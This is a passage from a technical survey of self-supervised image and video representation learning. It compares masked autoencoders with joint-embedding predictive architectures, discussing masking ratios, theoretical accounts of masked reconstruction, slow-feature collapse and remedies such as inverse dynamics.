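Kaiming He and colleagues argue that images need heavy masking because neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other. A model can fill in one missing patch by extending the colours and lines around it, without recognising anything. Missing words are harder to guess, and BERT, a language model trained to fill them in, typically hides only 15% of its text. In the image experiments, raising the share of hidden patches to 75% increased the linear-probe accuracy of a large vision transformer on ImageNet from 54.6% to 73.5%. Accuracy after fine-tuning depended less on the masking ratio, and any ratio from 40% to 80% worked well.

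The choice of which patches to hide also mattered.

| Hidden patches | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 75% | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| All but a regular grid, 75% | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| Large blocks, 50% | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Large blocks, 75% | 63.9 | 82.8 |

The regular grid keeps one patch in every four, so each hidden patch has a visible one beside it. This made the task easier and the reconstructions sharper, but the features were worse, as expected from the argument about copying. Large blocks remove nearby patches more thoroughly than random masking does, yet they gave the worst features at 75% masking, so making copying harder helps only up to a point.

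Random masking usually leaves some of a patch's neighbours visible. A patch that isn't at the edge of the image has eight neighbours, and 75% masking leaves an average of two visible. All eight are hidden only about 9% of the time. Two visible patches of grass are enough to guess the colour of a third, but not to guess where a cow's ear begins. Heavy masking makes copying from neighbours less accurate, probably more so for objects than for uniform backgrounds.

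He and colleagues also changed what the decoder had to predict. When it predicted only the 96 largest principal components of each patch, linear-probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3%. Accuracy rose to 73.9% when they rescaled the target pixels so that every patch had the same mean and spread, which strengthens local contrast. Both results suggest that fine detail is useful, which agrees with the argument about variance. However, the effects are small compared with that of the masking ratio.

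### Recognition scores in 2021

With longer training, the large masked autoencoder reached 75.8% accuracy with a linear probe. MoCo v3, a contrastive method for vision transformers, reached 77.6% with the same architecture. After fine-tuning, the masked autoencoder scored higher, at 85.9% compared with 84.1% for MoCo v3. Training the same network from random weights, using labels, gave 82.6%.

Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that the masked autoencoder's features were strong but not linearly separable. They tested this by fine-tuning only the last few of the encoder's 24 blocks. Accuracy was 73.5% with no blocks tuned, 79.1% with half of the last block tuned, and 81.0% with the whole block tuned. MoCo v3 did worse than the masked autoencoder whenever they tuned at least one block.

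The masked autoencoder also depended much less on augmentation. With a fixed central crop and no flipping, it still reached 65.7% accuracy with a linear probe and 84.0% after fine-tuning. Removing every augmentation except cropping lowers SimCLR's accuracy by 28 points and BYOL's by 13. Masked reconstruction can thus learn to recognise objects without the recolouring that contrastive methods need to suppress shortcuts.

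The fine-tuning scores are weaker evidence than they appear. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (Kong and Zhang, 2022) pretrained a masked autoencoder on a single photograph, then fine-tuned it on all of ImageNet.

| Pretraining of a base-sized vision transformer | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.9 |
| One photograph | 82.3 |
| All of ImageNet | 83.1 |

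One photograph provided 1.4 of the 2.2 points gained from pretraining, though it cannot have taught the model a thousand kinds of object. Kong and Zhang suggest that masking gives the network a good starting point that depends little on the images. When pretrained on 1,000 photographs, the masked autoencoder scored 13.8% with a linear probe and MoCo v3 scored 37.3%, but after fine-tuning the masked autoencoder led by 82.2% to 79.2%. A masked autoencoder can evidently be a better starting point for fine-tuning even when a linear probe can read less information about objects from it.

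### What masked prediction rewards

*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (October 2026) gives a more exact theoretical reason to expect masking to help. It compares ordinary and masked reconstruction in a linear autoencoder that encodes each image as a single number, its position along a unit vector *r*.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the pixels. Its diagonal lists the variance of each pixel, and its other entries show how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. If the model hides each pixel with probability ρ, the two losses contain these rewards for choosing *r*:

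$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top \Sigma\, r \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top (\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\, r$$

The difference arises because masking prevents a pixel from helping to predict itself. The product *r*ᵀΣ*r* is a sum over all pairs of pixels *i* and *j*, including pairs in which *i* and *j* are the same pixel. Under masking, a pair contributes only when *i* is hidden and *j* is visible. This happens with probability ρ(1 − ρ) for two different pixels, but never for a pixel paired with itself. Each pixel's own variance therefore drops out of the sum, leaving only the covariance between different pixels.

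Each loss also penalizes the squared size of the reconstruction. In the masked loss, this penalty discourages the encoder from relying on noisy pixels.

The paper proves that the change can decide whether the model finds a useful feature. It assumes that pixel *i* of each image has the value

$$x_i = \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{d}}\,\lambda u_i + \sqrt{\gamma_i}\, z_i$$

Here *d* is the number of pixels, β is the strength of the useful feature, λ is the amount of the feature in an image, and *u*ᵢ measures how strongly the feature affects pixel *i*. The last term is random noise that represents nuisance factors. It affects each pixel independently, with a variance γᵢ that differs from pixel to pixel.

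The theorem covers a linear model with no penalty on large weights. It assumes that λ and *u*ᵢ are Gaussian, that the noise variances average 1, stay above some positive minimum and have a finite second moment, and that the number of images *n* grows in proportion to *d*. If *n*/*d* is large enough, then with probability approaching 1, every direction that minimises the masked loss, averaged over all possible masks, is partly aligned with the useful feature. Unmasked reconstruction, which is equivalent to PCA, ends up with no alignment at any fixed *n*/*d* if the noise variances have no upper limit.

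If they do have a limit γ₊, PCA still fails under two further conditions:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\gamma_+ - \gamma}\right] < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\gamma^2}{(\gamma_+ - \gamma)^2}\right] = \infty$$

The first means that the useful feature is too weak to stand out from the noisiest pixels, and the second means that enough pixels have noise close to the maximum.

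This result requires the noise to differ across pixels. When every pixel is equally noisy, the theory predicts that masked reconstruction and PCA need the same number of images and recover the feature equally well. The theorem describes the solutions that minimize the masked loss, but does not prove that training finds them.

The "resampling" in the title refers to drawing a new mask each time an image appears in training. Reusing the same *K* masks for an image limits the number of prediction tasks it provides. For a weak feature, the theory predicts that this multiplies the number of images needed by

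$$1 + \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)} - 1\right)$$

At 75% masking, training with one fixed mask per image requires 2.7 times as many images as training with constantly changing masks, and training with ten fixed masks requires 1.2 times as many. This result relies on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but it agrees with the paper's simulations. New masks also improved the features of a vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes without random cropping or flipping. The advantage was much smaller with cropping and flipping, since a new crop places different content under the same mask.

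### When the background is shared too

The theorem treats nuisance factors as noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, but a field of grass violates this assumption because one patch helps to predict the next.

Suppose each patch is a single number with variance 1. A background texture repeats across three patches, and a part of the object spans two others. Within each group, any two patches have a covariance of 0.9. If a feature weights its *m* patches equally, its masked score is 0.9(*m* − 1), where the scores omit the common factor ρ(1 − ρ). For comparison, the table includes an unrelated patch with a variance of 9.

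| Feature | Unmasked score | Masked score |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated patch | 9.0 | 0 |
| Background texture over three patches | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Object part over two patches | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Masking removes all the reward for the unrelated patch, as expected from the theory. But the repeated texture still earns a larger reward than the object part, and its relative lead is larger than it was without masking. The texture stays ahead when the penalty is included. At 75% masking, the best use of the texture lowers the expected error by 0.74, compared with 0.30 for the best use of the object part.

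The outcome would change if the object covered more patches than the background. Masked prediction favours whatever is widespread and predictable, which may be the animal in a close-up and the field in a distant view. The result therefore depends on the choice of photographs, as it does with contrastive methods.

Real grass is less predictable than the texture in the example. The blades in one patch do not determine the exact position of those in the next. When several outcomes are possible, predicting their average gives the lowest expected squared error, and for a hidden patch of grass that average is close to a smooth green. The loss therefore rewards a model more for predicting the field's colour and brightness than for predicting individual blades.

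*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* draws a similar conclusion about repetition from a linear model that reconstructs both visible and hidden patches. Masking made the model learn features that recur across patches. The researchers consider this an advantage because many things people want to recognise also leave evidence in several parts of an image.

In a simulation where correlations faded with distance, however, the masked encoder gave the most weight to values at patch borders, because these best predicted the next patch. An encoder that favours covariance can thus learn to interpolate between neighbours, which heavy masking was meant to discourage.

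The researchers also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured which input pixels influenced each reconstructed pixel. In a picture of a horse, the reconstruction of one point depended on pixels in a person's shirt, while the reconstruction of background points depended on similar parts of the background. The influence was local early in training and spread later. Larger patches also widened it, but the masking ratio had a much weaker effect in this nonlinear network than in the linear model.

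### A hierarchy of hidden causes

The linear theory does not model objects. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that images come from a hierarchy of hidden variables. A variable near the top might determine that the picture shows a cow, variables below it the head and legs, and the lowest ones small patterns in the hide. Each variable depends on those above it and on some new random detail, and pixels are related to each other only through these variables.

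Their first theorem identifies, for any mask, a smallest set of hidden variables, *c*, that accounts for everything the visible and masked parts have in common. Their second theorem states that a masked autoencoder recovers all the information in *c*, up to a reversible rearrangement. It assumes that each step from hidden variables to pixels is reversible, makes similar assumptions about the encoder and decoder, and assumes that the model has the right number of dimensions for *c*.

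The level of *c* in the hierarchy depends on the mask. If the mask hides one small patch of the cow's flank, the surrounding patches share its local coat pattern, so *c* includes low-level variables. If it hides the whole flank, the hidden and visible parts may have in common only that they belong to a cow, so *c* is high-level. But if almost everything is hidden, the few visible patches may share only local detail with the patches beside them, and *c* is low-level again. The theory therefore predicts that masking works best at intermediate ratios.

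Kong and colleagues trained base-sized models at five masking ratios. They fitted linear probes on ImageNet photographs, then tested them on both ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes. They also measured shape bias, the share of answers that match an image's shape when its shape and texture suggest different classes.

| Share of patches hidden | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
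|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs (%) | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.1 | 67.4 | 63.0 |
| Accuracy on sketches (%) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Shape bias (%) | 13.5 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 20.1 |

All three measures were lower at 10% and 90% masking than at 75%, as predicted. The shape bias at intermediate ratios, which Kong and colleagues describe as high, is high only relative to the extremes. With a shape bias of 25.6%, the model still followed texture in about three of every four such answers. Shape bias barely changed between 25% and 75% masking, while accuracy on photographs rose by 14 points, so most of the benefit of heavier masking evidently came from something other than a stronger preference for shape. The score measures only that preference. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that a model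 can raise its score by suppressing texture without representing shape any better.

At 75% masking, widening each hidden square from 8 to 32 pixels raised accuracy on photographs from 62.6% to 73.3%, and on sketches from 10.7% to 28.3%. A 32-pixel square removes more nearby evidence than a 16-pixel one, so these results support the argument against copying better than the shape-bias figures do.

The theory doesn't require the high-level variable to be the object. "Meadow" could be as high in the hierarchy as "cow", and it would influence more pixels. If the visible and hidden parts share both, *c* contains both. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that random masking makes high-level features difficult to learn, and suggest that this is why contrastive methods do better with linear probes.

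### Masking without pixel prediction

If masking is responsible for the good results, a model should do about as well without reconstructing pixels. Kong and Zhang tested this with C-MAE, a contrastive variant of the masked autoencoder. It divides an image into two complementary sets of patches, treats them as two views, and uses InfoNCE to match their features position by position. After 100 passes through ImageNet, C-MAE reached 82.9% accuracy with fine-tuning, and an ordinary masked autoencoder reached 83.1%. After 400 passes, the figures were 83.1% and 83.2%.

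Kong and Zhang conclude that both methods work because they teach occlusion invariance, meaning that features change little when parts of the image are missing. In their tests, occlusion changed the features of masked models less than those of MoCo v3 or a supervised network. But a single photograph was enough to produce most of the fine-tuning gain, so the nearly equal fine-tuned scores of C-MAE and the masked autoencoder do not show that they learned the same things about objects.

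Their linear-probe scores differed much more, at 41.1% for C-MAE and 54.5% for the masked autoencoder. Most of this gap came from the placeholders that C-MAE's encoder received for missing patches. Without them, C-MAE reached 56.2%, although its fine-tuned accuracy fell slightly.

C-MAE also needed random colour changes, because training collapsed without them. Kong and Zhang suspect that the model could otherwise match patches by colour, the shortcut that SimCLR's recolouring suppresses. If they are right, masking alone did not remove this shortcut.

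The masked autoencoder also had a lower shape bias than C-MAE and MoCo v3, though a higher one than a supervised network. Kong and Zhang attribute the lower bias to the pixel target, which requires the model to reproduce surface detail.

With longer training, all their masked models relied more on texture. Kong and Zhang propose that such models quickly learn to complete the shapes of objects and then learn texture for the rest of training. This explanation is consistent with deep autoencoders learning fine, low-variance detail late, but it does not explain why C-MAE, which never predicts pixels, would shift too. A masked autoencoder's linear-probe accuracy also keeps rising with longer training, so better recognition scores can accompany greater reliance on texture.

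### How much of the image a prediction uses

Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that restoring a heavily masked image requires an understanding of whole objects and scenes. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (Yue, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examined how the decoder fills the gaps and found that it attends mainly to nearby patches. Yue, Bai and colleagues then replaced the decoder with simpler ones that had access only to a small neighbourhood.

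| Decoder | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, with access to the whole image | 82.9 |
| One convolutional layer covering 5 by 5 patches | 82.9 |
| Fixed weighted average over about 5 by 5 patches | 82.5 |

A local decoder was therefore enough for the full fine-tuning benefit. The model may still use the rest of the image, because the encoder can pass information between distant visible patches before the decoder receives them. Yue and colleagues did not report linear-probe scores for these decoders, and He and colleagues found that linear-probe scores depend much more on the decoder than fine-tuning scores do.

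Yue and colleagues also removed the masking. Linear-probe accuracy fell from 55.4% to 5.7%, and fine-tuned accuracy fell from 82.9% to 78.7%, about the same as without pretraining. They then trained the model to reconstruct a larger area around each patch from that patch's features. This raised fine-tuned accuracy to as much as 81.8% but left linear-probe accuracy at 5.6%. Using information from a wider area explains much of the fine-tuning gain, but only masking produced features from which a linear probe could recognise many objects. This is some of the strongest evidence that masked prediction teaches something that ordinary reconstruction does not.

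Researchers disagree about how locally the encoder attends. Yue and colleagues measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by how much it uses each. They found that this distance was shorter in a masked autoencoder than in DINO or a supervised transformer, and that it grew with the masking ratio. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) found long distances of about 80 to 120 pixels in every layer and concluded that the encoder attends globally from the first layer.

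Attention spread evenly over a 224-pixel image would have an average distance of about 117 pixels. Some of the long attention distances that Shrivastava and colleagues found may therefore reflect diffuse attention, which is only weak evidence that the encoder relates particular parts of an object to each other.

### Missing patches and changed textures

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested how well a fine-tuned masked autoencoder classifies damaged images, using 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 89.8% under the mildest blur and still 80.8% under the strongest. Blur removes much of an image's fine texture, so this result suggests that the fine-tuned model can classify many images from coarser information.

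To test the effect of occlusion, they hid the patches that received the most attention from the model. Accuracy remained high with half the patches hidden and was still 60.8% with 90% hidden. They take this to mean that the model can form a useful representation from whichever patches remain.

Another possible explanation is that the model recognises a speedboat by the water around it. If the model attends mainly to the object, the remaining 10% of patches may be mostly background. The experiment did not separate object patches from background patches. Hiding most of an image also resembles the pretraining task, so a masked autoencoder has an advantage on this test that may not extend to other changes to the image.

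The same model performed poorly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions that change the texture of familiar objects. He and colleagues had tested larger models on this dataset and on ImageNet-Sketch after fine-tuning them on ordinary photographs.

| Accuracy (%) | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, masked autoencoder | 48.3 | 59.9 | 64.4 |
| ImageNet-R, supervised from random weights | 49.4 | 50.9 | 50.3 |
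| ImageNet-Sketch, masked autoencoder | 34.5 | 45.3 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, supervised from random weights | 35.6 | 37.5 | 38.0 |

At the base size, masked pretraining was slightly worse than training on labels alone. At the largest size, it was ahead by 14.1 points on renditions and 11.6 on sketches. Large masked autoencoders can therefore be good starting points for models that cope with unfamiliar textures, but the models tested had also learned from more than a million labelled photographs. A linear probe on the frozen base-sized encoder that Kong and colleagues trained at 75% masking did much worse, correctly classifying 67.4% of ordinary photographs, 25.2% of renditions and 15.5% of sketches.

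## The view that models should predict features instead of pixels

A masked autoencoder has to predict pixel values for every hidden patch, including patches of grass where no model could guess the exact position of each blade. A latent prediction model predicts the features of the hidden part instead of its pixels. An encoder computes those features, so training can change what they contain. If they leave out the position of each blade, the loss doesn't penalize the model for failing to predict it. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, LeCun, who proposed this kind of model, gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of individual leaves on the trees beside the road.

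The pixel loss does little to make a model learn individual blades of grass, but it does reward predicting the field's colour correctly. A model that predicts features could ignore the colour too. This ability to ignore details is the main attraction of the approach, but it is also a weakness because nothing in the loss ensures that the model keeps information about the cow rather than the grass.

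### How a JEPA works

LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, built the version for single images, I-JEPA. One training step goes as follows:

1. The target encoder, a vision transformer, processes the whole image and outputs one vector per patch. I-JEPA picks four random blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, and uses the vectors inside them as targets.
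2. The context encoder processes one large block of the same image, minus every patch that belongs to a target block. On average, about a quarter of the image's patches remain.
3. The predictor, a narrower transformer, takes the context encoder's output and a placeholder for each patch in a target block, marked with its position. It outputs a predicted vector for each placeholder, and runs once per block.
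4. The loss compares the predictions with the targets.
5. Gradient descent updates the context encoder and the predictor. The target encoder's weights are a moving average of the context encoder's.

The loss is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j\in B_i}\lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j\rVert^2$$

where *M* is the number of target blocks, *B*ᵢ is the set of patches in block *i*, *s*ⱼ is the target vector for patch *j*, and *ŝ*ⱼ is the prediction.

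Predicting features again risks collapse, where the model produces the same vector for every patch. I-JEPA relies on the moving average to prevent this, much as BYOL does. Other JEPAs add a term to the loss. VICReg, for example, requires each feature to vary across the batch and penalises correlations between features, while SIGReg pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. Both terms keep the features varied, regardless of what they describe.

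### How well I-JEPA recognises objects

Assran and colleagues compared I-JEPA with a masked autoencoder of the same size, using linear probes.

| Linear-probe accuracy (%) | Masked autoencoder | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3 | 87.5 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 32.9 | 47.6 |
| Places205 (types of scene) | 55.0 | 58.4 |
| Counting objects in synthetic images | 90.5 | 86.7 |
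| Judging distance in synthetic images | 72.4 | 72.4 |

I-JEPA did much better at classifying species, where small differences between animals matter, and reached its ImageNet score after 300 passes through the data instead of 1,600. It also did better at classifying scenes, so its features evidently still contain a good deal of information about surroundings.

A more direct test kept I-JEPA's design and changed only the prediction target. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, a linear probe reached 66.9% accuracy when the model had predicted features and 40.7% when it had predicted pixels, although the pixel version trained for longer. But the choice of mask mattered at least as much. In a smaller I-JEPA, the four-block scheme reached 54.2% on the same test, while hiding random patches reached 17.6%. Random patches work best for masked autoencoders, so predicting features is an improvement only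 with a mask that suits it.

Assran and colleagues also trained a separate generative model to turn the predictor's output into images, and drew several samples for each prediction. The samples agreed on parts such as a bird's back or the top of a car, with the correct pose, but differed in fine detail and background. The researchers conclude that the predictor discards background information. This is encouraging, but it comes from a few example images and concerns the predictor, which is discarded after training. The encoder can still hold background information that the predictor could not guess from the context.

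### A dot on a still background

A wall is easier to predict than leaves in the wind, because a feature that describes the wall will still be correct in the next frame. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022), which LeCun co-authored, shows that models can fail badly by relying on such features.

The experiment used 17-frame videos of a dot moving in a square. A known action determined how far the dot moved at each step. The encoder turned the first frame into features, and the predictor used those features and the actions to predict the features of all the later frames. A linear probe was then trained to recover the dot's position.

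The researchers placed either random pixels or a CIFAR-10 photograph behind the dot. The background either changed with every frame or stayed fixed throughout a video but differed between videos. They trained a JEPA with VICReg, a JEPA with SimCLR's contrastive loss, and a model that reconstructed the frames, and tuned each separately for every noise level.

All the methods found the dot against a changing background. The JEPAs still found it when the changing noise was stronger, even without retuning, whereas reconstruction had to be retuned, which supports the argument about leaves in this case. Both JEPAs failed when the background was fixed. Reconstruction worked in all conditions as long as the brightest background pixel was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

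Sobal and colleagues explain the failure with a simple solution that brings the loss to zero. The encoder copies some of the background's pixel values, and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The prediction is perfect because the background is the same in the next frame. The copied values differ from video to video and are uncorrelated, so they also satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance terms. The same solution works for InfoNCE when the number of negatives is very large. This is another case of feature suppression, in which the encoder relies on a feature shared across frames instead of across augmented views.

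A second test had no noise. Each video contained three dots in separate colour channels. The known actions moved one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still.

| Error in locating each dot | Controlled | Random | Still |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR's loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
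| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPAs located the still dot well and the controlled dot poorly, though the two looked alike apart from colour. With VICReg, the error on the controlled dot was higher than an untrained network's (0.235). Reconstruction located both dots because every dot contributes to the pixel error. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* recommends joint embedding when the irrelevant features are strong, but that advice assumes that augmentation disturbs those features, and nothing here disturbed the background.

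### Why the background can win

Even if a solution has zero loss, training might never find it. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) discuss this gap in an appendix to *H-JEPA*, a paper on robot planning. They call the failure slow-feature collapse, in which features stay constant within each video and describe only its background.

In their model, every frame is a function of a background that stays fixed within a video, a foreground that responds to actions, and distractors that move unpredictably whatever the action. They make three assumptions:

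- a single frame is enough to identify the background;
- backgrounds vary continuously, so that no particular one has a positive probability of recurring;
- the protection against collapse depends only on how individual feature vectors are distributed over the whole dataset.

Then some encoder and predictor reach zero prediction error and satisfy the protection using only the background. The proof converts each background into a random number between 0 and 1, then maps those numbers onto whatever distribution the protection requires. The predictor only has to copy the encoder's output. VICReg and SIGReg both meet the third condition, so neither can rule out this collapse in the idealised setting.

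The second result concerns how well any predictor can do:

$$\min_F\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}(z_{t+1}\mid \xi_t,a_t)$$

Here *z*ₜ is the feature vector at time *t*, *a*ₜ is the action, *F* is the predictor, and ξₜ is the complete hidden state of the scene. The right-hand side is the variation in the next features that remains even given the complete state of the scene and the action. It is zero for the background and positive for anything that moves unpredictably.

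It is also zero for a robot arm whose action fully determines its next position, and for Sobal and colleagues' dot. An ideal encoder could therefore represent the dot without penalty, so the theorem does not explain why the trained encoder represented the background instead. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a bias in training itself. Copying the background is presumably easier to learn than predicting where an action moves an object.

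The experiments support this. DROID is a collection of real robot-arm videos in which the scene, lighting and objects change from one video to the next. In all fifteen runs of one test without a remedy, the predictor came to ignore the actions almost completely. Replacing a video's actions with those from another video changed the predictions by less than 5%. Simulated environments with the same background in every video did not need the remedy, because encoding only that background would give constant features, which SIGReg prevents. The problem arises when the background stays still within a video but differs between videos, as most real backgrounds do.

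### Choosing features as a set

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that it is a mistake to ask how predictable each feature is by itself, because a JEPA selects features as a set. Let *Y*ₜ(*S*) be the values at time *t* of the features in a set *S*. Among the sets that exactly fill the representation's capacity, they prove that ideal training selects

$$S^\star \in \arg\max_S\; I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

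This is the set of features whose present values give the most information about their own future values. The proof assumes that the method for preventing collapse makes the features follow one fixed distribution, and that prediction errors are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

Suppose the representation holds 10 bits and a video's fixed background offers at least 10 bits of detail. An encoder that records only the background scores 10, because the next frame repeats all of it. If the encoder instead gives 4 of those bits to the position of a walking cow, and the present frame leaves 1 of the 4 unpredictable, the score falls to 9. The highest-scoring encoder therefore leaves out the cow, even though most of its movement is predictable. It would include the cow only if the background had fewer than 10 bits of predictable detail. If the background were redrawn at random in every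 frame, for example, recording it would score 0, and recording the cow would score higher.

Unlike earlier accounts, the set view also predicts that features may include something unpredictable if it helps predict the other features. For example, a traffic light that changes at random is unpredictable, but its current colour helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride. If the features describe the cyclist, it may help to keep the light as well. Levy and colleagues tested this with collages of two photographs and a small coloured light, using a representation of only three numbers. At each step one photograph changed, and the light's next colour was always random. The more reliably the light indicated which photograph would change, the more accurately a probe could recover the light's colour from the features.

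In another experiment, the collage held two pairs of photographs, and a photograph could move to its partner's position in the next frame. When the researchers made this movement more reliable in one pair, the features represented that pair better and the other pair worse, although nothing about the other pair had changed. So an encoder can represent an object less well because something elsewhere in the picture became easier to predict. These collages are very simple, and the researchers present them as tests of the direction of each effect, not its size in large models.

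### Remedies and what they cost

Inverse dynamics adds a small network *I* that has to work out the action from the features before and after it. For an action with *d* components, the added loss for each step is

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert I(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\rVert^2$$

If the features never change within a video, they contain no information about the individual actions beyond what the scene provides. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss then cannot fall below a fixed value, which is 1 if the actions have unit variance and the background provides no information about them. A model that encodes only the background therefore incurs at least this loss.

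The DROID score measures how closely planned arm movements follow an expert's path. A score of 100% is a perfect match, and 0% is no better than keeping the arm still. Models with the inverse-dynamics term reached about 31%. Without it, the models trained with the strongest SIGReg term in one series ended at −81%.

The inverse dynamics term requires recorded actions, which most video lacks. It also encourages the model to encode only what those actions affect. In the three-dot test, inverse dynamics located the controlled dot well but the still one scarcely better than guessing. The same problem would arise for an object that the camera observes but the actions don't affect.

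Zhang and colleagues tried a substitute that needs no actions, which was to reward features that change over time. This kept the predictor sensitive to actions, but no run did reliably better than a motionless arm. Rewarding change also favours distractors, and a strong enough reward favours any movement.

A simpler option for contrastive models is to change how negatives are chosen. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) traces the failure to this choice. Negatives usually come from other videos, which a model can easily tell apart by their fixed backgrounds. Negatives from other moments of the same video share its background, so the model can't use the background to pick out the right frame.

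They tested this on the moving dot and on films of a real pendulum with added noise. With the usual negatives, taken from other videos, and strong fixed noise, the error rose almost to that of guessing. With the new negatives, taken from the same video, it stayed close to the error of a network trained directly on the correct positions or angles. In plots of the pendulum features, the usual negatives produced a separate cluster for each video, while the new ones arranged all the frames in a ring according to the pendulum's angle.

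The method works worst when the noise changes on a timescale close to the length of a video, because the noise is then too slow to average out and too fast to cancel. Longer videos reduced this error but did not remove it. Each video also has to show a wide range of the system's states. Periodic motion is a problem because the loss pushes apart frames that show the same state. Gulati and Nemenman tested only InfoNCE-style losses.

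Using negatives from the same video creates a more basic problem for object recognition, because an object's identity stays as constant as the background. A cow remains a cow throughout the video, so the negatives share its identity and the loss no longer rewards the encoder for representing it. The dot and pendulum experiments measured position and angle, which do change, so their success is little evidence about identity. Sobal and colleagues' result also does not prove that a JEPA would drop an object's class, since class and background would both be trivial to predict and would compete for space in the representation.

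Levy and colleagues' results suggest another approach, choosing a feature that matters and adding a loss for it. When they added a loss for reconstructing one photograph in the collage, the encoder's features also represented its partner better, but the competing pair less well. This approach requires knowing in advance what the representation will be used for, which self-supervised learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

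### Actions recognised by their setting

The problem also occurs with data other than dots and models other than JEPAs. *Removing the Background by Adding the Background* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes models that label a video "playing soccer" because they detect a soccer field, even when the person on it is doing a cartwheel.

Their remedy picks one frame *x*ₖ from a video and blends it faintly into every frame *x*ⱼ:

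$$\hat{x}_j = (1-\lambda)\,x_j + \lambda\,x_k$$

The weight λ is random and at most 0.3. The same frame is added throughout the video, so it cancels when one frame is subtracted from the next, leaving the motion only slightly weaker. The static part of the picture does change, so it becomes a less reliable cue when training matches the blended video with a different crop of the original.

The researchers added this to MoCo, pretrained it on a large collection of human-action videos, and fine-tuned the result. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 86.8% on the action dataset UCF101, and from 36.3% to 55.4% on another, HMDB51. The blended frame accounts for only part of this gain, because the new version also took negatives from other parts of the same video, much as Gulati and Nemenman later proposed. When the researchers added the blended frame to three older pretext tasks, which use no negatives,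 accuracy rose by only 2.5 to 4.4 points.

Background cues also help models classify the videos in both datasets. An earlier model reached 85% on UCF101 after training on only three frames per video. The gain of 14.5 points on Diving48 is better evidence, because this dataset of competitive dives was built to reduce that bias and the setting reveals much less about the correct label.

### When nothing moves

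I-JEPA learns from single photographs, in which neither the cow nor the field moves. The dot experiment depended on a difference in movement, so its result does not directly apply to I-JEPA. Inverse dynamics does not directly apply either, because there are no actions to recover.

The argument about copying partly applies to photographs too. There, the counterpart of a slow feature is one that stays the same across the picture, such as the lighting, the season or the colour of a wide field. If the visible patches always reveal this feature, an encoder could encode it in every patch's vector and the predictor could copy it without error. Unlike SimCLR, I-JEPA does not recolour its images, so context and target share their overall colours. As with video, this shows that a poor solution exists but does not show that training finds it.

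How often the targets include the object also depends on the photographs. In the earlier examples, a cow fills a square of side 0.3 in the corner of an image, or of side 0.5 in the centre. If each target block is a square covering 17.5% of the image, the cow makes up about 3% of the target area when it is in the corner and about 55% when it is in the centre. The photographs in ImageNet, on which Assran and colleagues trained the models in the table, are much closer to the centred example.

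An object can also be the least predictable part of a picture. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) gives the example of a street with pavement, a parked car and open sky, where the hidden region might contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. I-JEPA makes only one prediction, so it has to compromise among these possibilities. The easiest way to reduce its error on such a region may be to represent the pavement well and the hydrant vaguely. The paper's version adds a random variable that lets the predictor produce several different completions, and it improves on I-JEPA with matched architectures and training.

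Levy and colleagues' traffic light example suggests why this need not happen when part of the object is visible. A cow's head may be hard to predict from the field around it, but it can be worth encoding because it helps predict the features of the hidden legs. I-JEPA's 79.3% accuracy on ImageNet rules out anything like the total failure with the dot, but it doesn't show how much of that accuracy comes from information about the places where animals and objects usually appear.

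## How much do the representations depend on backgrounds?

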